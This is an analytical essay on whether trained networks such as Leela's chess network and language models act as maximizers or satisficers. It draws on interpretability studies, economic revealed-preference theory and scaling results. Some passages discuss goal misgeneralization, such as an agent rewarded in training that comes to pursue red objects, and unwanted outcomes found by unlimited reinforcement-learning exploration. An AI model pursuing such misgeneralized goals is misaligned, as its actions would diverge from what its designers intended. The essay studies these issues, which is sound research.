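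Other systems do take an argmax over estimated values. The strongest network of Ruoss and colleagues does this with a loop that tries every legal move. An agent trained by Q-learning learns to estimate Q(s, a) and then usually picks the action with the highest estimate. MuZero, which a third commenter gave as a counterexample, learns a model of its environment and searches it before each move. The first premise is false of each of these systems as a whole, even if it is true of the network inside it.

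A more careful version of the premise is that the network itself doesn't compare actions by their consequences. This claim is about what happens between the network's input and its output, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly in chess.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network with the external search switched off. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network doesn't, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. Because the network keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares, they could overwrite one square's information with what the network computes for a slightly altered position, then measure how the output changed.

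The network's choice of first move depended heavily on the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Overwriting that square in a middle layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Overwriting the most sensitive of the unrelated squares lowered them by 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that often carries information from the later square back to the square of the first move. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier to read the later move from the network's internal state, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of classifier was right 15% of the time on a network with random parameters.

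This is good evidence that the network computes something about its own future moves. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with others. They also chose unusually complex positions, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) disrupted the squares that one line of play depends on in a set of 609 puzzles. The network often switched to a different line, as one would expect if it had information about both. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the signal there was weak. How strongly later moves mattered depended on the type of position.

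In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of a newer Leela network into small components, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as "a square that an enemy rook defends". For each position, they listed the 100 components that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. Of all the components on the two lists, an average of only 7% appeared on both, and under 2% did when the network strongly favored one move. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network processes its candidate moves in parallel.

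In one of their positions, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, which works only because no black piece can recapture. When they copied the "enemy rook defends this" component onto the pawn's square, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The score of a move therefore depends on how the opponent could answer it. The final softmax makes each move's probability depend on its score relative to the others, so the network compares moves by at least some of their consequences. Nobody has yet written down the full procedure, and it may not resemble the orderly tree search of a classical engine.

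The network doesn't always use the results, however. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranks first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. These puzzles showed the same signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, but later layers overrode the solution. Leela's network also has a value output, which estimates the chances of winning from a position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's preferred move. So a network can contain look-ahead, and even good estimates of value, while its policy returns something other than the argmax of those estimates.

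Results from other domains are mixed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites work that found planning inside agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and other work that found language models doing arithmetic with rules of thumb instead of a general method. The premise may hold for some networks, and for some inputs to a single network.

Millidge recognized that a direct optimizer might form inside a network but thought it unlikely to be powerful, because a network has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop back, and tree search seems to need both repetition and branching. One reply was that nobody knows what structure a direct optimizer requires. Leela's 15 layers are evidently enough for some look-ahead, but probably not for a deep search.

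Language models can also get around the limit, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. A model that reasons step by step can write down a candidate answer, check it, reject it and try another, with one pass through the network for each word. Millidge regarded this kind of reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization. Training can then turn the results back into an amortized policy. Developers commonly let a model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforce the chains of reasoning that succeed, so the model later produces similar chains with less trial and error.

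### The function and the procedure

The second premise fails for a different reason. A chess program could look up each position in a table that lists the best move for every position, then play that move. It evaluates a fixed function and compares nothing, so it isn't a maximizer under this premise, yet its shortfall is zero in every position. Chess programmers have built such tables for positions with seven or fewer pieces by working backward from positions where the game is over. A table for the whole game would be too large to build, since chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

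David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels: what it computes and why, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that runs it. Two cash registers can both add correctly even if one works in decimal and the other in binary. In Marr's terms, the table and a perfect search program are identical at the first level but entirely different at the second.

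A policy's shortfall depends on the probabilities it gives to actions, so two policies with the same probabilities have the same shortfall however they compute them. The claim that a trained policy never computes an argmax is about how it arrives at those probabilities. One can reserve the word "maximizer" for systems that search, but then learning that a network is not a maximizer doesn't help us determine how large its shortfall is or whether more capacity would remove it.

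Conversely, a program can take an explicit argmax on every move and still play terrible chess. If it lists every legal move and always plays the one that wins the most material this turn, it will capture a rook with its queen even when the opponent can recapture.

Moving from the second level to the first also undermines the fourth step. Simon's satisficer has to search and to know when to stop, and a network that produces its answer in a single pass does neither. If the lack of search disqualifies a network from being a maximizer, it also disqualifies it from being a satisficer. If only the choices count, a network without an argmax could be either. In both cases, the absence of an argmax doesn't establish an aspiration level, and evidence for one would have to come from the network's choices.

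A weaker form of the argument concerns agents that compare only a few options. Turner has objected to describing human thought as an argmax over plans, because people usually consider a handful of plans and avoid whole classes of others. Critics answered that choosing the best of a handful is still an argmax, over a smaller set. Both descriptions fit, and an agent that chooses this way can fall far short of the best action without having any standard of "good enough".

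For example, suppose an agent draws n plans at random, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and takes the best. The expected value of its choice is 10n/(n + 1), which is 7.5 with three plans and 9.9 with 99. A satisficer with a level of 8 accepts the first plan between 8 and 10, so it averages 9 however many more plans it could examine. An agent that considers three plans may look more easily satisfied than this satisficer, but with more capacity it does better on average once it can consider more than nine plans.

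### What the network approximates

The usual reply to this argument is that a trained network approximates an argmax even if it doesn't compute one. The straight-line policy in the three-state example performed no search, but its errors came from copying the best action imperfectly. Whether this holds for another network depends on its training target.

Training a network to copy examples typically means minimizing the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the network gives to the example's action a in situation s. If the examples for some situation show action A 70% of the time and B 30%, the policy that minimizes this average gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. If they always show the same action, it gives that action a probability of 1. With unlimited capacity and data, the network therefore reproduces the frequencies in its examples.

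The reply is right when the training examples show the best action. Ruoss and colleagues trained their behavioral-cloning network to copy Stockfish's top-scoring moves, so any mismatch is an approximation error.

Leela's target, the share of search visits that each move received, comes close to this. For puzzles where Leela's network finds the correct move and then loses it, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reran the search used in training to reconstruct the target. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it had the most visits in 99.4% of cases. A program with a perfect copy of this target would go wrong about 7% of the time if it sampled its moves, but almost never if it always took the most probable one. The network therefore fails on these puzzles almost entirely because it doesn't match its target.

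The reply is much weaker for a language model that has learned only to predict human text. Such a model is trained to match what people write, including their mistakes. If 60% of the writers who discuss some question answer it correctly and 40% repeat the same error, a perfect model will make the error 40% of the time. At a sampling temperature of zero, it would always give the more common answer, so it would always be right in this case but always wrong if the error were more common. More capacity brings the model closer to human writing, which brings it closer to the best answer only where people tend to give that answer.

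The model may still have to find good actions. To predict the next move in the record of a game between strong players, for example, it has to work out which moves are strong. One participant in the debate over Millidge's claims took language models' skill at imitating goal-directed people as a sign that they do something like search internally. Another answered that training on so much text might have produced rules of thumb that lead to the same behavior. Either way, the training target contains an argmax only where the people who wrote the text computed one.

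Most language models learn to predict text and are then trained on rewards. If a penalty keeps the model near its starting point, the target is the compromise between reward and reference policy described earlier, which itself falls short of the best action. The reply fails in that case too, unless it is changed to mean that the network approximates the argmax of reward minus penalty. That is true, but almost any behavior is the argmax of some objective, and the shortfall is measured in the value of actions, which doesn't include the penalty.

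Without a penalty, reinforcement learning would seem to have the best action as its target, as a policy that earned less than the maximum could still improve. But it learns only from actions that the policy has tried. For a softmax policy under the simplest method, the expected change in the score of action a at each update is proportional to

π(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s))

where V(s) is the average value of what the policy now does in state s. The first factor makes rare actions slow to learn. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9. If the policy chooses the better one half the time, the product is 0.25. If it chooses the better one once in a thousand times, the product is about 0.001, and the score rises 250 times more slowly.

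Turner gives an extreme case, a video-game agent that could collect a million points through a glitch that requires a sequence of 300 exact actions. Even if the agent had a 50% chance of getting each action right, it would complete the sequence about once in 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts, so no real training run would reinforce it. Training therefore produces a policy that doesn't use the glitch, even though the argmax of the reward does. Turner concludes that success in training doesn't make a policy a maximizer of the training reward. Someone defending the reply can correctly say that unlimited experience would eventually include the glitch, but this shows how much the definition of a training target depends on assuming unlimited experience.

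### Unlimited compute and unlimited data

Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* predicts that with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best action, while an amortized system converges to "the best description of the training dataset". Extra computation lets the amortized system model the data more exactly, and the result can be no better than the data.

Millidge gave the example of asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contain only present-day speculation about what such a book might contain, so a better model would imitate that speculation more faithfully. Millidge therefore concluded that, if dangerous behavior is rare in the data, a more accurate amortized system should be safer, and the main danger is that it generalizes wrongly.

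Commenters objected that the amount of data is not fixed. In reinforcement learning, developers spend extra computation largely on gathering more experience. Unlimited computation would produce an unlimited dataset. If exploration left nothing out, that dataset would contain every outcome a direct optimizer could find, including unwanted outcomes. Checking the data for them might be as hard as controlling the direct optimizer's search.

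Leela's training shows how this can work on a limited scale. The network guides a search, which usually picks better moves than the network would alone, and the network is then trained on those moves. The improved network then guides a stronger search. In each round the network approaches the distribution of its data, as Millidge says, but the data also move closer to the best play from one round to the next. If this cycle could continue until the search made no mistakes, converging to the data would mean converging to the argmax.

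Another objection was that one can describe any behavior as a distribution. If a dataset lists the best action in every situation, a network that models it perfectly never falls short. Millidge's limit claim is therefore best read as predicting a permanent shortfall only for networks that learn from a fixed set of imperfect examples, as language models do before any training on rewards. It gives no reason to expect a shortfall where a search or a reliable reward keeps improving the examples. It doesn't predict an aspiration level in either case, because a network that copies imperfect examples copies the good and bad actions at whatever rate they occur.

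### Outside the training situations

Suppose that a network does match the best action everywhere in training. The three-state example shows how little that guarantees elsewhere. The rule a = s² gives the best action in states 1, 2 and 3, but so does every rule of the form

a = s² + c · (s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3)

because the added term is zero in all three states. In state 4 the rule gives 16 + 6c, which is 16 if c is 0, 22 if c is 1, and 4 if c is −2. If the best action there is 16, only the first of these policies has no shortfall. All of them have the same perfect record in training. The original straight-line policy could not have fitted the three states in more than one way, so extra capacity has removed the shortfall in training while leaving the behavior outside it undetermined. What the network does in state 4 depends on which of the many fitting rules the training method happens to favor.

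The same ambiguity affects objectives. Turner describes an agent that is rewarded for reaching a goal, where the goal is also the only red object in every training environment. Training that selects for reward then selects equally for reaching red objects. An agent that pursues reward and one that pursues red objects would both pick the best action throughout training, but they would act differently once the goal was blue. The agent that prefers red objects might pursue them with great skill, so it could be a maximizer in the new environment and still have a large shortfall by the designer's measure. Turner now thinks agents that pursue reward itself are somewhat more likely than they seemed in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward when this kind of training begins.

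Beren Millidge's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" accepted that an amortized policy can look like a direct optimizer on the training distribution, but added that it may diverge from one by any amount elsewhere. Millidge nevertheless expected the policy's behavior in new situations to stay near its past behavior and to improve with capacity at a predictable rate. A commenter doubted this because the known regularities concern performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the other data a system might meet.

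The procedure a network uses begins to matter here. If the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a win, a search program would need only the new rule, while a table of best moves would keep giving the old answers until someone rebuilt it. A network that has learned some look-ahead could fall anywhere between the two. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the puzzles in which Leela's network finds the winning move and then loses it most likely never occurred in its training. The look-ahead carried over to these unfamiliar positions and found the move, but learned preferences that had served the network well in training carried over too. They were wrong in these positions and had more influence on the output.

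## Whether choices alone can tell the two apart

The absence of an argmax inside a network doesn't settle whether the network has an aspiration level, so we can look at its choices next. Suppose an observer can offer an agent any set of options as many times as they like and record how often it picks each one. Economists have shown that, without further assumptions, the observer can learn nothing about satisficing from this record.

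### Any record fits some satisficer

Dean describes two cases for an agent that always makes the same choice from the same set. If a satisficer examines options in one fixed order, its choices look exactly like those of a maximizer that ranks the acceptable options first, in search order, and the unacceptable ones below them, by value. Both always take the highest available option in that ranking. If the order can change from one set to the next, a satisficer can produce any choices, since every option could be good enough and the agent could have taken the first one it saw.

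Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, extended the analysis to agents that choose differently on different occasions. Their agent has a fixed aspiration level and a fixed value for each option, with no ties. It examines each set in a random order and takes the first option that reaches the level. If none does, it takes the best. In their example, the agent faces three options, a, b and c, and searches them in these orders:

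| Search order | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/12 |
| a, c, b | 1/6 |
| b, a, c | 1/3 |
| b, c, a | 1/24 |
| c, a, b | 1/8 |
| c, b, a | 1/4 |

If a and b are acceptable and c is not, the agent takes whichever of a and b it meets first. Option a comes before b in three of the orders, whose probabilities add up to 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 3/8, so the agent picks a with probability 3/8, picks b with probability 5/8, and never picks c. If no option is acceptable, it examines all three and always takes the best. If all three are acceptable, it takes the first one it meets, which is a with probability 1/4 and b or c with probability 3/8 each.

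The model is impossible to refute because it allows every option to be acceptable. Aguiar and colleagues prove that any record of choices fits a satisficer of this kind (Proposition 1). They set the aspiration level below the value of every option. Then, for each set of options, they pick a distribution of search orders in which each option comes first exactly as often as the agent chose it. Even an agent that takes the worst option 90% of the time fits the model, as a satisficer that usually meets the worst option first.

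### What satisficing rules out when any option may come first

Aguiar and colleagues also assume that every option in a set has some chance of being the first one the agent meets. The agent will then sometimes choose any given acceptable option from every set that contains it, and will never choose an unacceptable option when an acceptable one is available. An observer who has seen choices from every possible set can therefore identify the acceptable options as the ones the agent sometimes chooses from every set they appear in.

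With this assumption, satisficing has testable content. Theorem 1 shows that a record fits such a satisficer if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Randomness occurs only among the options that the agent always sometimes chooses. From any given set, it picks any other option either every time or never.
2. Revealed preferences contain no cycles. An option is revealed preferred to another if the agent sometimes picks it when both are available, and strictly preferred if the agent never picks the other one from that set. If a chain of preferences leads from a to b, then b cannot be strictly preferred to a.

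An agent that always picks a when a is available, but picks b half the time when offered only b and c, breaks the rule about randomness. For a satisficer, the random choice between b and c would mean that both are acceptable, so it would sometimes meet b before a and take b. A satisficer of this kind also can't produce a cycle, such as always picking a over b, b over c, and c over a.

The satisficer with a level of 8 and options worth 10, 9 and 2 meets both conditions. It chooses at random between the 10 and the 9 whenever both are present and takes the 2 only when there is nothing else. An observer could work out from its choices that the 10 and the 9 are acceptable and how often the agent meets one before the other. But the observer could not learn that the 10 is worth more, because differences in value above the level don't affect the choices. The same choices would also fit an agent that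 examines every option and is indifferent between the 10 and the 9.

The observer learns less if some sets are missing from the record. An unacceptable option may then look acceptable because the agent only saw it next to worse ones. The observer can be certain that an option is acceptable only if the agent sometimes picked it and sometimes didn't when choosing from the same set.

### Why a softmax network passes

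A softmax policy gives every option in every set a positive probability, so it cannot break the rule about randomness. No option is ever strictly preferred to another, so there can be no forbidden cycle either. Aguiar and colleagues note that any record in which every option has some chance of being chosen passes both conditions trivially.

One might object that this satisficer needs a different distribution of search orders for every set. Aguiar and colleagues also study a stricter version, with a single distribution over orderings of all the options that exist. The agent draws an ordering, follows it, and skips whatever is not on offer. Its choices must meet a further condition called total monotonicity. Part of this condition is that adding an option to a set never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. The drop in an existing option's probability must also get smaller as the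 set gets larger. In one of their examples, an agent picks a from {a, b} 20% of the time, from {a, b, c} or {a, b, d} 19% of the time, and from all four options 17% of the time. Adding c costs a one percentage point in the small set but two in the larger one, which violates the condition:

0.20 − 0.19 − 0.19 + 0.17 = −0.01

Softmax meets this condition too, because it is the random utility model with Gumbel errors, and a record fits a random utility model exactly when it satisfies total monotonicity. A softmax policy's choices therefore also fit a satisficer that draws its search order from one fixed distribution and finds every option good enough. Aguiar and colleagues show that when every option always has some chance of being chosen, this kind of satisficer and random utility models fit exactly the same records.

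A satisficer that matches softmax is easy to construct for the values 10, 9 and 2 at a temperature of 1. It picks the first option to examine by softmax over all three, and the second by softmax over the remaining two. It accepts the first available option it examines. If only the 10 and the 9 are available, it takes the 10 whenever the 10 comes before the 9, which happens 73.1% of the time. Softmax over those two options picks the 10 at the same rate.

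This agent's aspiration level has no effect on what it does. It picks good options because it tends to look at them first, so its search order determines its choice probabilities, as values do in softmax. It meets the theorem's definition of a satisficer but would not show the restraint that makes satisficing interesting.

Small samples can also make a softmax policy look like a satisficer with a working level. If an observer samples the same softmax policy 100 times from each set, there is about an 86% chance that the 2 never appears when something better is available. The record would then look like that of a satisficer with a level between 2 and 9. With a network, the observer can avoid this mistake by reading the probabilities from the output.

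Economists have begun to apply revealed-preference tests to language models, treating the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the purchase. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no study has yet run the standard checks for preference cycles on policies trained with some of the newer objectives. Such checks could expose inconsistent choices, but a version based only on which options have nonzero probability would pass every softmax policy, whatever its values.

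### Behavior does not fix the goal either

So far the observer has known the values of the options. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the observer has to infer them as well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, noise and bias. The observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

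For any policy π, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because the planner could output π whatever the reward is. So even a complete description of an agent's behavior doesn't narrow down its reward function without some assumption about how the agent plans.

A chess network that often plays the second-best move could be a poor maximizer of its chance of winning. It could equally be a perfect maximizer of a reward that gives 1 for whatever move the network plays and 0 for any other, or a perfect minimizer of the negative of that reward. The network has no shortfall under the second description and the largest possible shortfall on every move under the third.

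Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these contrived descriptions. They measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any pair that fits the policy, a short program can apply the planner to the reward to recover the policy, and another short program can turn the policy into any of the contrived pairs. Each contrived pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds very little complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

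They also argue that the description people would consider reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones. A reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture supported by examples, and the results also depend on using a programming language in which the conversions are short. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a trained network's policy alone doesn't establish whether the network has a standard of good enough or maximizes with errors, because both are claims about a planner.

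In chess, an observer can fix the reward by choosing to measure the chance of winning, but the planner remains unknown because one policy shows only how the planner acts on one reward. A satisficer and a softmax agent may produce similar policies for one set of values and very different ones for another, so the way to tell them apart is to change the values.

### Raising the value of the best action

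Raising the best of the three options from 10 to 14, with the others still at 9 and 2, has much the same effect as the earlier rise to 20. Softmax at a temperature of 1 picks the best option about 99% of the time, while a satisficer with a level of 8 and a random search order picks each option as often as before.

| Agent | Picks the best at 10 | Picks the best at 14 | Shortfall at 10 | Shortfall at 14 |
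|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 73% | 99% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Softmax, temperature 2.16 | 60% | 91% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Satisficer, level 8, random order | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Satisficer that accepts anything and tends to meet better options first | 73% | 99% | 0.27 | 0.03 |

A temperature of 2.16 gave the softmax agent the same starting shortfall as the satisficer. The softmax agent's shortfall hardly moved after the change, because its mistakes became rarer but larger. An observer should therefore compare how often the agent picks the best option as well as how much it loses.

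The test's main limitation is that it works only if the search order does not track value. The satisficer in the last row, built to match softmax, violates this condition because raising an option's value moves that option forward in its search order. The condition seems roughly true of people looking at a display of unfamiliar items. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose and found that the early part of the search was random with respect to value, although people looked at some areas of the display more than others. The condition is false of a program like Leela Chess Zero, whose network is trained to suggest the promising moves first.

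Gradually lowering the value of an acceptable option can distinguish the two even when the order tracks value. If the 9 is lowered, a satisficer with a level of 8 keeps choosing it some of the time until its value drops below 8, then never chooses it while the 10 is available. Softmax at a temperature of 2.16 picks it 29% of the time at 8.1 and 27% at 7.9. A sudden drop in the choice rate at the same value in many different sets would be good evidence of a level. If the agent perceives values with some error, though, the rate falls more gradually, which is harder to distinguish from softmax.

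The test also requires stakes that matter to the network, and a network may not work harder for an outcome it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries, and fitted a noisy-maximization model that predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. Then they gave the models writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the result won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Plain instructions to make an effort produced the preferred work 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better.

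The flat response to better prizes does not alone show that the models had a standard for their writing and stopped once they met it, because the prizes may not have worked as incentives. A test that changes the stakes should therefore use stakes that training rewarded. In chess, the test would compare positions where the best move has a 60% chance of winning with similar positions where it has a 90% chance, keeping the second-best move at 58% in both.

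Researchers can also change the stakes during training. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, point out that a network's loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, is known and easy to alter, whereas researchers have to infer a person's values. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, about 1.3% of which showed it. They set the weight β, which determined how much a missed case mattered compared with a false alarm, to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and averaged the predictions of many training runs at each weight.

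If the network believes that the probability of pneumonia is γ, the score that minimizes its expected loss is

βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ)

With β at 0.99, an X-ray of average risk should receive a score of about 56%, although its probability of pneumonia is 1.3%. The network's scores closely followed this formula. Given what it had learned, the network responded to the stakes almost as a maximizer would.

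If a fixed capacity were the only limit on a network, training it on a given loss should produce the lowest value of that loss, because the network could also have learned whatever it learns when the loss is weighted differently. Caplin and colleagues found instead that training with a lower weight on pneumonia always gave better results, even when they scored the network by the higher weight. The pattern fits a model in which the learner weighs accuracy against a cost of learning. This cost is hypothetical and need not correspond to computing time, so the result may only reflect how hard it is to train on a loss with lopsided weights. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) reports that people fail the same test in many existing experiments. It also notes that some experiments have only two levels of incentive, which leaves few comparisons to check.

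The X-ray experiment did not test for an aspiration level. It also compared different networks, because each change of weight required new training. It can therefore show how stakes affect what a network learns, but not whether a trained network settles for a "good enough" option when a better one appears.

### Records of search

Simon's theory describes a process, so a record of the process can reveal more than the final choice does. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, gives two predictions for when an observer can see which options an agent examined and in what order. The agent should choose the last option it examined, unless it examined them all. The better the best option found so far, the more likely the agent should be to stop searching.

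The experiment with written-out sums, which Dean ran with Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin and published with them in 2011, used a related kind of record. The computer paid participants for whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to keep the best sum found so far selected. A satisficer should switch only to larger sums and stop once one passes the level they consider good enough. Participants switched to a smaller sum in only 10% of rounds. A fixed level for each combination of set size and difficulty correctly described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with the simpler sums and 78% with the harder ones, compared with 50% for arbitrary stopping.

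The three economists then tested noisy maximization on the same data. Their model assumes that participants look at every option, misjudge each value by a random amount, and take the one that seems best. The errors followed the distribution that produces softmax, and the amount of noise could differ between combinations. For sets of 40 hard sums, the fitted model predicted that people would miss the best option 44% of the time and lose $2.48 on average. They actually missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30. The model also predicted more switches to worse sums than people made. Some form of satisficing would have fitted any set of final choices. The record of intermediate choices could have favored noisy maximization, but satisficing fitted it better.

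The same record helped distinguish a standard from a calculated threshold. Because the computer might already have recorded a participant's selection, searching became less worthwhile as time passed, and an optimal searcher would have lowered its threshold. The data showed no sign of this. Of the comparisons each model allows, 24% contradicted a fixed threshold and 32% a falling one. The participants seem to have used a rule of thumb instead of calculating the best threshold.

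A trained system leaves a usable record of its search only if it examines options one after another. A chess engine can log its search, and a language model that reasons in writing lists at least some of the answers it considers, though it may compute others without writing them down. A network that answers in a single pass may have no search order to record. Leela's network, for example, appears to process candidate moves in parallel.

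### Levels that adapt to the options

All these tests assume a fixed level. Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, study a satisficer whose level can vary with the set of options. Such an agent can make choices that no random utility model allows. Suppose its level is 9.5 when the options are worth 10 and 9, but 8 when an option worth 2 is added. It never takes the 9 from the pair, but takes it half the time once the 2 is added. Under softmax, adding an option can only lower the probability of the others. Aguiar and Kimya show that an observer can distinguish this kind of satisficing from random utility even with a limited record of choices.

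Failing this test can be evidence against noisy maximization, but passing it doesn't rule out satisficing, because many satisficers also obey the random utility conditions. Failing also doesn't prove that a network satisfices. A language model reads all the options together, so an added option might change how it evaluates the others.

An adaptive level also weakens the changed-stakes test. If the level rises to 12 when the best option rises to 14, the satisficer chooses the 14 every time and responds to the change even more strongly than softmax does. It would still be a satisficer by Aguiar and Kimya's definition, but its level would no longer be a stable standard of "good enough".

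More flexible models fit more records of choices and so explain less. In *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, Kashaev and Aguiar (2021) allow both an agent's preferences and the options it notices to be random. Without restrictions, their model fits any record. They consider two restrictions: the mix of preferences is the same for every set of options, and the chance of noticing exactly a given group of options does not rise as the set grows. The model still fits any record under either restriction alone, but some records contradict the two together. Someone who proposes that a network satisfices therefore has to say how its search order and satisficing level may vary before any evidence can count against the proposal.

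### Changing the network or looking inside it

Changing the network's capacity and changing the stakes work best together. If the shortfall shrinks as capacity grows, that counts against a fixed satisficing level, unless the larger network happened to learn a higher one. If the shortfall persists, it could come from a fixed level or from softmax noise in the training target, and changing the stakes can then distinguish them.

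Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an agent's behavior, but researchers can also examine a network's internal computations. Caplin and colleagues are skeptical of this approach because they consider modern networks too complex to analyze as a whole, so they ask only whether a network behaves as if it followed a simple model. But researchers don't need to understand a whole network to look for an aspiration level. If there is one, some internal quantity should change from "reject" to "accept" at the same value in many situations, and altering that quantity should change which actions the network takes. The level would have to affect the scores before the final softmax, because adding the same amount to every score in the softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged.

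Internal evidence can also count against satisficing. A satisficer misses the best option because it stops before finding it. In the puzzles where a winning move ranks first in a middle layer of Leela's network and later layers override it, the network had already found the best move. An observer who saw only the final moves could wrongly conclude that it had stopped too soon.

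## Whether the shortfall shrinks with larger networks and added search

Chess is a good setting for measuring how the shortfall changes with a network's capacity, because a strong engine can supply moves close to the best ones. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that a rating list for chess programs rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444 on April 19, 2026. Both play far better than any human. Researchers can compare a network's move with the engine's in any position, or play the two against each other to measure the difference in strength.

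The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, in which only differences between ratings matter. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points on average, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Ratings earned against different groups of opponents are not comparable. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. A rating also reflects shortfall only indirectly, through the games lost as shortfalls on many moves add up.

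### Larger networks

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on the same Stockfish evaluations. They then held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs, including Stockfish with the settings that had produced the training labels.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
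| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (made the labels) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

As the networks grew, their gap to the labeling engine fell from 686 points to 452 and then to 412, which would raise a network's expected score against it from about 2% to 9%. We would expect this improvement if limited capacity caused the shortfall, whereas a fixed aspiration level would produce none. Each larger network might have learned a higher aspiration level, but then the level would not be a stable standard.

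The experiment was a weak test of satisficing, however, because a loop outside these networks always plays the move with the highest estimated value. The system could not choose a move with a lower estimate, so only the estimates improved with capacity.

Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 networks, which output a move directly, predicted human moves correctly 55.4% of the time with 5 million parameters, 56.6% with 23 million and 57.1% with 79 million. Here too, larger networks came closer to their training target, which in this case includes human mistakes.

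### Why a gap remains

Ruoss and colleagues doubted that size alone would close the gap to Stockfish, the engine that labeled their training data, and their results offer some support for this. Between 9 and 136 million parameters, each doubling of the network added about 60 rating points on average, but the next doubling added only 40. At 40 points per doubling, a network would need about 340 billion parameters to match Stockfish. This is a rough extrapolation, because each rating has a margin of error of 15 points or more.

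A remaining gap doesn't show that the network has a standard of "good enough", because it can have other causes. The labels were imperfect. Stockfish produced them by dividing its time equally among the legal moves, and it gained 224 points when it could spend roughly the same total time on the position as a whole. A network that copied the labels perfectly would still have been that much weaker than the stronger version of Stockfish. The networks also lacked the history of the game, and the separate check for repeated positions can't help a network plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

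The amount of data also matters. Among networks with 9 million parameters, those that learned a value for every legal move solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, compared with 65.7% for those that learned only Stockfish's top move. Each position supplies about 29 values but only one top move, and an experiment with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that the extra data explained the gap.

Architecture, the way a network arranges its computation, can matter more than size. The strongest network of Monroe and colleagues, which has 191 million parameters and picks its move in a single pass, reached a rating of 2374 in a tournament where the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues reached 2299. The smaller network also used about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move. An older Leela network with 195 million parameters, built from layers that mostly combine information from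 neighboring squares, reached only 2096.

Those three networks also differed in their training. Monroe and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained networks of about 4 million parameters that differed only in how they represent the relative positions of squares. The new method, which adapts to the pieces on the board, added 83 points over the simplest alternative. A network that used it performed as well as the full-sized network without it, despite being only about 60% as large. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore have quite different capacities for chess.

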